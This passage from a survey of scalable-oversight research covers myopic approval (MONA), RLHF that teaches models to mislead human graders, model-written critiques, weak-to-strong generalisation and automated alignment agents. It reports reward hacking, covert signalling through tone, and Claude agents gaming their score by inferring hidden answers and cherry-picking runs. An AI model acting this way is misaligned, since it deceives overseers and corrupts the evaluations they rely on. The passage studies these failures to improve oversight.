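The safety argument excludes approval based on what actually happens after an action, and Farquhar and colleagues tested this condition too. In the loan task, they let a frozen model make the decision after each summary and used the result as the approval. Although the optimisation was still myopic, the summarising model again learned to signal nationality through tone, and the frozen model responded to it.

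This affects many systems that developers describe as process supervision. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a method called Math-Shepherd avoids the cost of human marks by having a model continue from each step several times. The step's score is the share of continuations that reach the known answer, so if six of eight succeed, the step scores 0.75. Another method, PRIME, also derives its step scores from final results. Such scores may make models better at math. But they reward a step for leading to the right answer, whether or not a person would endorse it, which makes these methods degenerate implementations by the standard of the safety argument.

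An overseer can base approval on a person's prediction, an observed result, or many things in between. The overseer could approve only steps that would help the overseer finish the task, which is very safe but restrictive. The overseer could also predict how useful the step will be to the agent, or ask a prediction market. A market might reward a hidden hack, because traders could foresee that it will score well without saying why. Farquhar and colleagues expect safety to decline as approval depends more on outcomes, until the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

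*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to explore this range. In the original researchers' published data for a neural-network agent, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with simple classifiers trained to predict honest and dishonest behaviour. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

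The absence of hacking is weak evidence for the safety property. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Hacking would likely be absent whether learned approval is safe or merely too poor to teach the agent anything. Longer training could distinguish these explanations, because the agent would then learn either to do the task or to block the camera.

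### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained to maximise that reward. Whether this is a real loss depends on how good the measure is. In the programming task, the measure was so easy to game that MONA produced better programs. In Go, where winning is exactly what the designers want, MONA would probably do worse. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who approved only of moves that made sense at the time would have discouraged it.

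Developers could make an agent more capable by counting rewards from the next few steps. In Camera Dropbox, this helped when the approval was unreliable, but counting rewards from too far ahead brought the hacking back. Developers must also choose how much the agent does in each step, because MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that recognises the expected tests and prints the stored answers. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but they may greatly limit what a very capable agent can do.

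Farquhar and colleagues recommended trying better monitoring before MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They thought MONA could be useful in special cases where developers cannot tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them all.

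## Model-written critiques for human graders

Grading every step of a model's work does not help if the grader cannot tell good steps from bad ones. Recursive reward modelling addresses this by using already trained models to help people grade the next, harder task. One simple form of help is a written critique. For example, a grader about to approve a program might reject it after reading that it crashes on an empty list.

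The promise of model-written critiques is that they become more helpful to graders as fast as the work becomes harder to grade. Most experiments have measured whether people find more flaws with critiques than without them, which is an easier test.

### Approval without correctness

Better grading is meant to prevent models from learning to look right rather than be right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this failure by asking people to judge outputs from models before and after RLHF.

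In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer against the story. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. The graders did not know which outputs came from the model after RLHF.

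Human feedback throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes. One reading model learned from a general reward model based on people's votes in Chatbot Arena, and another from a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

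| Experiment | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that graders approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. The programming graders spent slightly longer on programs from the model after RLHF, so they had not become careless. That model wrote more convoluted code that still passed the graders' own tests. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but only the RLHF model's program passed every test the grader wrote.

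The reading results have a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training software had cut stories of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive.

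Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they used the newer model but cut the stories short again, the reward hacking still disappeared, but accuracy hardly improved. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. They did find that the software had also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information by design, because human evaluators often lack information too.

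The graders' mistakes were real, so the study still shows that people can come to approve more of a model's work even though it has not improved. But it is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Scalable oversight mainly concerns models that could do a task properly but get more reward by misleading the grader, and the models in the reading experiment usually could not have done the task. The programming experiment is closer to that case, because the model usually saw the whole problem and the reward came from tests that were too easy.

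### How one model helps to train the next

In the chain that Leike and colleagues proposed, the user grades the first agent, A₁, without help. A₁ then helps the user grade A₂, and A₂ helps the user grade A₃. If A₃ writes research papers, for example, A₂ might check that the experiments were sound and that the text reports their results accurately, but the user still gives the grade.

Model-written critiques only work if the critic's task is simpler than the task it helps to grade. Finding a bug in a long program may be hard, but once a critic has pointed to the line, a person can often confirm the bug quickly. The user can then also train the critic by rewarding critiques that turn out to be right.

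The helpers must also cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the data in a research paper is invented, the next agent has no reason not to invent it. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent divide up the evaluation and another look for omissions. Gaps become more dangerous as the chain grows, because the user does a smaller share of the grading and relies more on earlier agents. A critic that never reports a certain kind of flaw could pass this blind spot on to later agents.

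Stronger models will probably write better critiques but also make subtler mistakes. The promised safety property depends on critiques improving at least as fast as mistakes become harder to find.

### Finding flaws and explaining them

In an early test at OpenAI, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people looked for flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some of them could read eight critiques from a model, and they found about 50% more flaws than those who couldn't. Other people wrote some summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw, which graders found 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The share of criticisms that were valid was about the same, at 71% and 73%, so graders with critiques weren't simply accepting everything the model wrote.

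The number of flaws a grader finds cannot show whether a model's ability to explain flaws is improving as fast as its ability to recognise them. Suppose a small model's summaries contain 100 flaws, of which the model recognises 50 and explains 40 to the grader. A larger model's summaries contain 100 subtler flaws, of which it recognises 80 and explains 50. The larger model helps the grader find more flaws, but it leaves 30 of the flaws it recognises unexplained, compared with 10 for the smaller model.

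Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities. The model wrote two summaries for each question, and the researchers measured:

- **Producing:** the average quality of a summary.
- **Recognising:** the quality of the summary that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Explaining:** the quality of the summary chosen by means of critiques. The model criticised both summaries, a person judged how serious each criticism was, and the researchers took the summary with the less serious one.

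If a model can explain every flaw it recognises, choosing by critiques should work at least as well as choosing by the model's own rating. The gap between them is:

explanation gap = quality when choosing by rating − quality when choosing by critiques

For summaries, the gap was positive and stayed about the same as models grew. It was also positive for logic puzzles, but negative for addition and multiple-choice reading questions, where critiques worked better than ratings. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap closes as models grow, and concluded that larger models may still have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques.

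This comparison could have produced evidence against the promise, because a widening gap would mean that models were learning to notice flaws faster than they learned to explain them. The test is still imperfect, because a model might recognise a bad summary from its writing style without knowing what is wrong with it, and because the gap does not include flaws that the model fails to notice.

The result was more favourable when the researchers compared the models' ability to produce answers with their ability to explain flaws in them. People found it harder to criticise larger models' summaries, but larger models were also better at criticising their own. On this task, critiques improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticise. The trend was less consistent on the artificial tasks, and the researchers did not know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning. They had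 trained the models only to imitate people's answers and critiques, so the training did not reward hiding anything.

### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, so that the researchers would know where the bugs were. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered programs, and OpenAI trained the critic on these ratings.

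In one example, a program is supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". It checks whether the file's path begins with those characters, so a file in a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT pointed out this weakness but also exaggerated other problems in the program.

CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. CriticGPT also reported many more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone.

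Catching more bugs often meant raising more false alarms, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real problem. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but did not know which setting would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have had to train models on grades given with and without critiques and compare the models, which was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, and acknowledged that critics might introduce biases of their own. They also described critiques as only the first step of recursive reward modelling.

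An experiment in their appendix is more relevant to the promise. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one correct and one faulty, and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running the code. Critiques did not significantly help. The researchers had generated many solutions to find pairs that were hard to judge, but the critic wrote just one critique of each solution. They suspect this difference in computation explains the result. If so, a stronger critic or more attempts might have helped, but this critic did not provide enough help when the work became harder.

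McAleese and colleagues also tried to measure how much the models could detect but didn't mention in their critiques. They trained classifiers to detect altered code. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. The classifier was therefore a poor measure of what a model can detect, and the researchers left the comparison with critiques to future work.

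### Judging an AI that is usually right

A grader's accuracy can also improve without the grader scrutinizing answers any better. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 55%. A model answers 70% correctly, both on the questions the person knows and on those they don't. If the person accepts the model's answer whenever they don't know, they reach 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%. The pair does better than either alone, but the person has caught no errors on the questions where they needed help.

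Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspect that this happened in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, the 2022 study in which people with a chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot, and accuracy was highest when people had exchanged none. This fits the suspicion but does not prove it, because harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear in the study's reading task.

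For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 people to answer 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that its answers were mostly but not always correct. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

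Participants with this guidance were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so trusting it would have worked at least as well as either method. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it. But participants moved towards its answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to tell the difference.

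Poor guidance may explain much of this. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The study tested one simple kind of help from a 2023 model, and Recchia and colleagues caution that it provides little evidence about other methods. The study does establish a useful baseline, the accuracy of a person who always trusts the model, as the judge does in the OpenTrust example.

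One alternative is to give people only some of the cases. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) does this for fact-checking, with an AI rater that is more accurate overall than a typical person. It uses confidence scores to choose which cases people judge, and compares ten kinds of AI assistance for those judgments. The combined verdicts can beat the AI alone if people are more accurate than the AI on those cases, even if they would be less accurate on the whole set.

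### Code reviewers in everyday use

AI critics have since become ordinary programming tools. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that checks every proposed code change at OpenAI. By October 2025, it was also checking more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search a whole codebase and run programs.

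The designers chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a high value according to this formula:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with an 80% chance of being correct saves an average of 48 − 5 − 2 = 41 minutes. One with a 10% chance loses an average of 8 minutes, since 6 − 5 − 9 = −8. Under this formula, a model should therefore not comment on doubtful problems unless the possible damage is large. For training, where false alarms matter less, OpenAI uses separate automated checks that are more sensitive. In recursive reward modelling, a person with assistance does the work of those checks.

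In a talk with the same title, Trębacz says the aim is for people's ability to verify code to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. The evidence from everyday use is encouraging but indirect. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both and take this as a sign that oversight has not weakened much.

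These rates don't include bugs that the reviewer misses. Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. If Codex began to make mistakes that the reviewer overlooks, the rates might not change. In a test limited to bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found fewer in Codex's code than in human code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computation. Trębacz and colleagues write that there is "no clean direct measurement" of whether the reviewer keeps its advantage over the model that writes the code. They also warn that teams may treat a clean review as proof of safety.

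### Weak critics for strong models

In June 2026, Jin, Li and colleagues introduced, in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, a method that uses critiques without human graders. A weak model criticises a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model then revises it. They reason that a weak overseer who cannot solve a problem or judge the answer may still give useful advice, such as to check a missing condition. They present the method as an effective path to scalable oversight.

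With critiques from a smaller model, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 improved from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. On difficult science questions, it improved only from 50.5% to 52.0%. When the researchers counted a question as solved if any of 16 answers was right, the science score rose from 83.8% to 90.4%.

Each revised answer took more computation than a single answer, and the comparison did not include a model that revised without a critique, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. On IFEval, the researchers also reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find them. With 16 attempts, the score was still 88.0%, compared with 77.8% without revision and 90.8% with ordinary critiques. Saunders and colleagues had tested revision without critiques in 2022. When they chose the best of several revisions, it seemed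 to work better than revision with critiques.

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as if it had received the critique. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. IFEval accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still there at the end of training. On 121 held-out science questions, a smaller model improved from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3%.

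The experiments show that a weak model's comments can help a stronger model use what it knows. This could be valuable, because commenting on a solution is often easier than producing one. But the training depends on known correct answers. The filter also removes critiques that lead to wrong answers, so the experiments can't test what happens when the critic misleads the model and nobody can tell.

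The method also reverses the roles in recursive reward modelling, where critiques help a weaker overseer decide what to reward. In this method, the stronger model receives the advice and decides how to use it. That works if the model is trying to answer correctly, but a deceptive model could ignore the advice. Jin and colleagues did not measure whether any person or weak model became better at judging answers, so the benchmark gains provide almost no evidence about whether oversight keeps pace with model capabilities.

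*Critique-RL* (2025) includes a small test of what happens as the gap between critic and model grows. A 7-billion-parameter critic improved the answers of a 72-billion-parameter model, but less than it improved the answers of smaller models. The critic may have missed more of the large model's errors, or the large model may have made fewer errors. The gain in accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, but the share of errors the critic finds at each model size could.

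## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Debate, step-by-step grading and model-written critiques are all meant to give a model better feedback than an unaided overseer could. Weak-to-strong generalisation instead trains the strong model on the overseer's flawed feedback and relies on what the model has already learned. For example, a model that can write complicated code has probably also learned, to some extent, to recognise whether the code does what the user asked. The overseer then only has to draw out that ability, and imperfect labels may be enough.

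Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested training a strong model on a weak model's labels in 2023 and measured success by performance gap recovered (PGR). In April 2026, AI agents raised the PGR on one version of the problem almost to its maximum. This is an unusually clear case of using a score as a proxy for progress on safety.

### A small model in the overseer's place

Nobody can yet observe people supervising a superhuman model, so Burns and colleagues had small models supervise large ones. The supervisor, a small model trained on correct answers, labelled new examples and got some of them wrong. The student, a strong model, then learned from those labels. A performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it matched the ceiling, a copy of the strong model trained on correct answers.

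The student might learn only to reproduce the supervisor's answers, including the errors, which would give a PGR of zero. It might instead learn the task the supervisor was attempting, and answer correctly where the supervisor could not. A positive PGR is therefore evidence against pure imitation.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest.

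| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A bonus for confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the gap was small | A chain of models of increasing size, each supervising the next |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the responses, without the preference labels |

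The confidence bonus rewards the student for high confidence in its own answer, even when that answer differs from the supervisor's label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Burns and colleagues estimated that GPT-4, supervised this way by a GPT-2-level model, typically performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

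The poor result on ChatGPT preferences matters most for alignment, because developers use predicted preferences as the reward in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that, without new techniques, RLHF will probably work badly for superhuman models.

They also found that students often improved at first and then began to learn the supervisor's errors. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.15 compared with the end of training. But as in debate training, finding that moment requires access to the correct answers.

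### Differences from the real problem

Burns and colleagues listed several ways their experiment might be too easy. The first is that future models may be much better at imitating their supervisors. Developers train models on vast amounts of human writing, so a superhuman model could probably predict a person's mistakes very well. The students in the experiment had no such practice at predicting small models, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors.

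Two further tests suggest that this difference is serious. In one, the researchers compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of error. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, because it had no pattern to copy, but it hardly improved on them when it could reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly.

The other test made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, phrased as somebody's opinion. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence bonus. The same method can therefore recover most of the gap or almost none of it, depending on how easily the student can imitate its supervisor.

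The second difference is that the strong models' training data probably included examples of people performing similar tasks. Superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out because no text demonstrates it. The evidence is more reassuring here. In a small experiment, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised newer vision models that had learned from images without any labels, and the PGR was still around 0.5.

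Burns and colleagues also stated the assumptions behind their wider plan, which was to draw out a superhuman model's knowledge of, say, whether a statement is honest or a program is dangerous, and ideally use it as a reward. The plan assumes that this knowledge can withstand some optimisation, but their experiments did not include reinforcement learning. It also assumes that a model fresh from pretraining has no long-term goals and is not pretending to be aligned. They wrote that the trust needed in high-stakes settings would not come from "strong benchmark performance alone".

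### Claude agents take over the research

The purpose of the 2023 plan was to align a model well enough that it could safely do alignment research. By 2026, agents were already researching weak-to-strong supervision. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported the results of giving the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the team, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had also worked on the 2023 experiments.

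The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. Some of the test data came from the same collections as the training data, and the rest came from other collections to check how well a method worked on unfamiliar examples.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Each agent was then given its own workspace and a deliberately vague direction to explore. The agents shared findings and code, and could submit predictions to a remote server that returned a PGR. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, they reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

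This was a large improvement, but the researchers and agents did not work on equal terms. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code.

Starting the agents in different directions helped. Without this, they soon converged on similar ideas, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, notes that they still reached almost three times the human score. Most of the methods that the study describes work by deciding which of the supervisor's labels to trust:

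| Method | How it works | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Truth direction | Looks inside the strong model for a feature that separates contradictory answers, and gives more weight to labels that agree with it | 0.93 |
| Label correction | Estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong, and combines its labels with the strong model's own view | 0.78 |
| Overlap | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the strong model groups them | 0.75 |
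| Confident examples first | Trains on the supervisor's most confident labels, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Learnability | Softens the labels that the strong model finds hardest to learn | 0.62 |

### Transfer to maths, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues next applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, judging whether maths answers and code were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse than its supervisor on code. That method relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much less accurate for code.

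They also tried the label-correction method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which responses people found helpful. The score on held-out data rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the one that had scored 0.78.

A simplified version of the calculation helps to explain the failure. Let s be the strong model's own probability that response A is better, and t the chance that the supervisor's label is right. If the supervisor chooses A, the corrected probability is:

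corrected probability of A = (s × t) / (s × t + (1 − s) × (1 − t))

Suppose a supervisor who is right 70% of the time picks A. If the strong model gives A a 20% chance, the corrected probability is 37%, so the method overrules the supervisor. If the strong model gives A a 48% chance, the corrected probability is 68%, and the label hardly changes. According to Wen and colleagues, the preferences of Sonnet 4's base model were too weak to correct many labels.

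They suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew. They had asked it to choose A or B immediately, without letting it reason first. They may be right, since they tested only one method in one way. But they also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets where the agents found them. This could also explain the null result, and one null result is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

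### Raising the score without solving the problem

The agents also found ways to raise the PGR that had nothing to do with weak supervision. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or identified which model had written a solution and how often that model was right. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the best result. Others used changes in the returned score to infer some of the hidden answers.

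The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic says the researchers detected the hacks and disqualified the entries. They had also chosen the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to game than maths or code.

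A common safeguard is to test a method on data unlike its training data, where a shortcut should stop working. But on maths and code, some methods that exploited patterns in the dataset passed these tests too, probably because the new data shared those patterns. The new maths problems came from a different competition, but the most common answer may well have been the right one there too. The new code problems were harder examples from the same collection.

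The PGR (performance gap recovered) was both the agents' target and the evidence of their progress. By the likelihood test, a score that agents can raise in many ways is weaker evidence that they have solved the problem. Selecting the best of many runs can noticeably raise the score by itself. If a method's true PGR is 0.50 and luck gives each measurement a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 runs will score about 0.63 on average.

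The PGR of 0.94 on maths is better evidence than the 0.97 on chat, because the agents developed the method on chat data and could not choose it for its maths score. A PGR that high on a new task would be surprising if the method worked only because of quirks in the chat data.

### Whether PGR measures what a model knows

The experiments provide good evidence that the method drew out what the strong model knows, mixed evidence that it would do the same for other models and data, and almost no evidence that the resulting model will behave well where nobody can check it. A PGR of 0.97 might suggest that all three are true.

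PGR is a reasonable measure of how much ability a method draws out on a task, if the answers come from the strong model. An agent that checks a program by running it also gets a high PGR, even though the strong model has contributed nothing. A high PGR can also mean that the knowledge was easy to draw out. Burns and colleagues found that for their largest models, a prompt with five correctly answered examples worked about as well as fine-tuning on many language tasks. Wen and colleagues guarded against this by including a carefully optimised prompt among their baselines.

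The PGR becomes meaningless when the supervisor and the ceiling have nearly the same score. If the supervisor scores 70.0%, the ceiling is 70.1% and the student scores 71.5%, the PGR is 1,500%. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a PGR of 1,537.5% for a model trained to prefer harmless responses. The same model had a negative transfer score on another harmlessness dataset.

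The ceiling also has to reflect what the strong model can do. Suppose a model could score 95% but holds back, scoring 80% even when trained on correct answers. If it also scored 80% when trained on weak labels, its PGR would be perfect even though it scored 15 points below its ability.

### Whether a high PGR carries over

The transfer tests by Wen and colleagues had one clear success, one partial success and a null result on the production model. Other studies also suggest that gains may not carry over. Le and colleagues trained student models to predict people's preferences, then tested them on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. Existing methods often did well on new examples from the training dataset but transferred unreliably to the other datasets.

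They proposed a remedy that keeps the student's internal representations close to the original model's. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. But one student trained on HelpSteer3, which was also among the agents' training data, did 4.69 points better than its supervisor on one new dataset and 2.61 points worse on another.

Those tests changed the data after training, but the supervisor might also have to label data unlike anything it learned from, as people would when they supervise superhuman work. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tests this case with images. The student did worse than its weak supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

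The truth-direction method may be especially fragile. One of its components, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. Truth has this property, but so do other features, such as whether a certain person would agree with the statement. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested CCS and similar methods on data with such distracting features. In one dataset of political claims, most methods detected the speaker's political leaning instead of whether the claims were true.

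Canavan and colleagues argue that standard datasets make these methods look better than they are. In these datasets, truth is often the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and the model can answer every question. Real data may lack all these advantages. In a search for malicious code, for instance, nearly all the examples may be harmless. No method they tried was reliable under these harder conditions, and combining methods helped only partly. They did not test the agents' full method, which also uses the supervisor's labels and might therefore do better.

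### Models that behave well only where someone can check

Weak-to-strong experiments test students on questions that the weak supervisor gets wrong. If a student misbehaved on all such questions, its accuracy and PGR would fall. But PGR, like a judge's MCC, counts only questions with known answers. A model that behaved well on those questions and differently on the rest could have a perfect PGR.

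Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, came closest to testing for selective misbehaviour. They trained students on a weak model's labels about which responses were harmless, and added a second objective that pulled the other way. In some runs, this objective directly rewarded harmful choices. In others, it rewarded helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness. They then looked at the new errors that the conflict had caused:

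deception score = new errors where the strong model knows the answer and the weak one does not / all new errors

Here, a model "knows" an answer if it gives that answer at least 75% confidence after training on correct labels. If the conflict causes 100 new errors and 30 of them fall in the supervisor's blind spot, the score is 0.3.

In the reward model experiments, deception scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. The scores rose as the gap in ability between the models grew. The students were still more accurate than their supervisors in most cases, including some with a conflicting objective. Someone who checked only whether the student outperformed its supervisor could therefore have missed where the new errors were.

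The supervisor's labels give the least guidance on questions it does not understand, so a competing objective should have the most influence there. This explains the result more simply than Yang and colleagues' interpretation that strong models deceive weak ones, because it doesn't require the student to know what its supervisor can check. Yang and colleagues found that the deception score grew faster than the blind spot, which rules out errors spread evenly over all questions but not this simpler explanation. Using only the supervisor's correct and confident labels did not help, which also fits the simpler explanation, because those labels give no direct guidance on the questions the supervisor finds hard.

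They acknowledge a similar ambiguity for students trained without a conflicting objective, whose errors may simply come from wrong labels. The experiment is still a useful warning, because errors concentrated where the overseer cannot see them are dangerous whatever their cause. But it does not show that any model deliberately behaved well only when someone could check.

Some methods that raise PGR might make a deceptive model harder to correct. The confidence bonus rewards a student for favoring its own answer over its supervisor's, and label correction replaces the supervisor's labels where the strong model confidently disagrees. Both are sensible if the strong model's answers are honest and usually right, as they were in experiments where researchers could confirm the gains against correct answers. If the model had other goals, it would help rewrite the labels meant to correct it.

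The safety argument therefore depends heavily on the 2023 assumption that the original model is not pretending to be aligned, and a high PGR does not test that assumption. Researchers could test it directly by deliberately training a strong model to misbehave in ways its supervisor does not know about. They could then measure whether training on weak labels removes the misbehavior, including on kinds of questions the labels never covered.

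### Evaluation as the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If agents can try hundreds of methods cheaply, researchers most need measures that agents can optimise without overfitting. Wen and colleagues recommend giving agents several datasets from different domains and testing the results on entirely new ones. In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used several benchmarks and a hidden one, and found that optimising for a single benchmark did not generalise. Anthropic adds that people should inspect the agents' methods as well as their results.

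The researchers say that in April they could still understand and verify the agents' ideas in far less time than it would have taken to come up with them. They expect this to change if agents are rewarded only for results, and suggest training agents to keep their work understandable.

Anthropic also hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could help with research that has no clear score. For example, agents trained with these methods might learn to judge whether a research project is well planned. The methods would then be applied to problems without known answers, where nobody could calculate a PGR to check whether they had worked.

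In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why this step is difficult. Nobody can directly measure how well training carries over to a task that nobody can evaluate. Selecting research for human approval also tends to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents now optimise PGR, a measure that people invented. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents eventually to design such measures too, and a flaw in one would affect all the later research that relied on it.

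## Whether safety progress can be measured apart from capability

When agents can raise almost any score they are given, what the score measures matters a great deal. Scores on a benchmark described as a safety benchmark may still rise whenever a developer trains a larger model. In that case, a higher score is weak evidence that the developer's safety technique works.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compares safety benchmarks with a general measure of capability to investigate how often capability gains are presented as safety progress. The paper calls this safetywashing, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

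### How the comparison works

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that every test had the same mean and spread.

They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This one combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, because models that do well on one test usually do well on the others. A model's value on the combination is its capability score. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

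Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the two rankings agree. For n models with no ties, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

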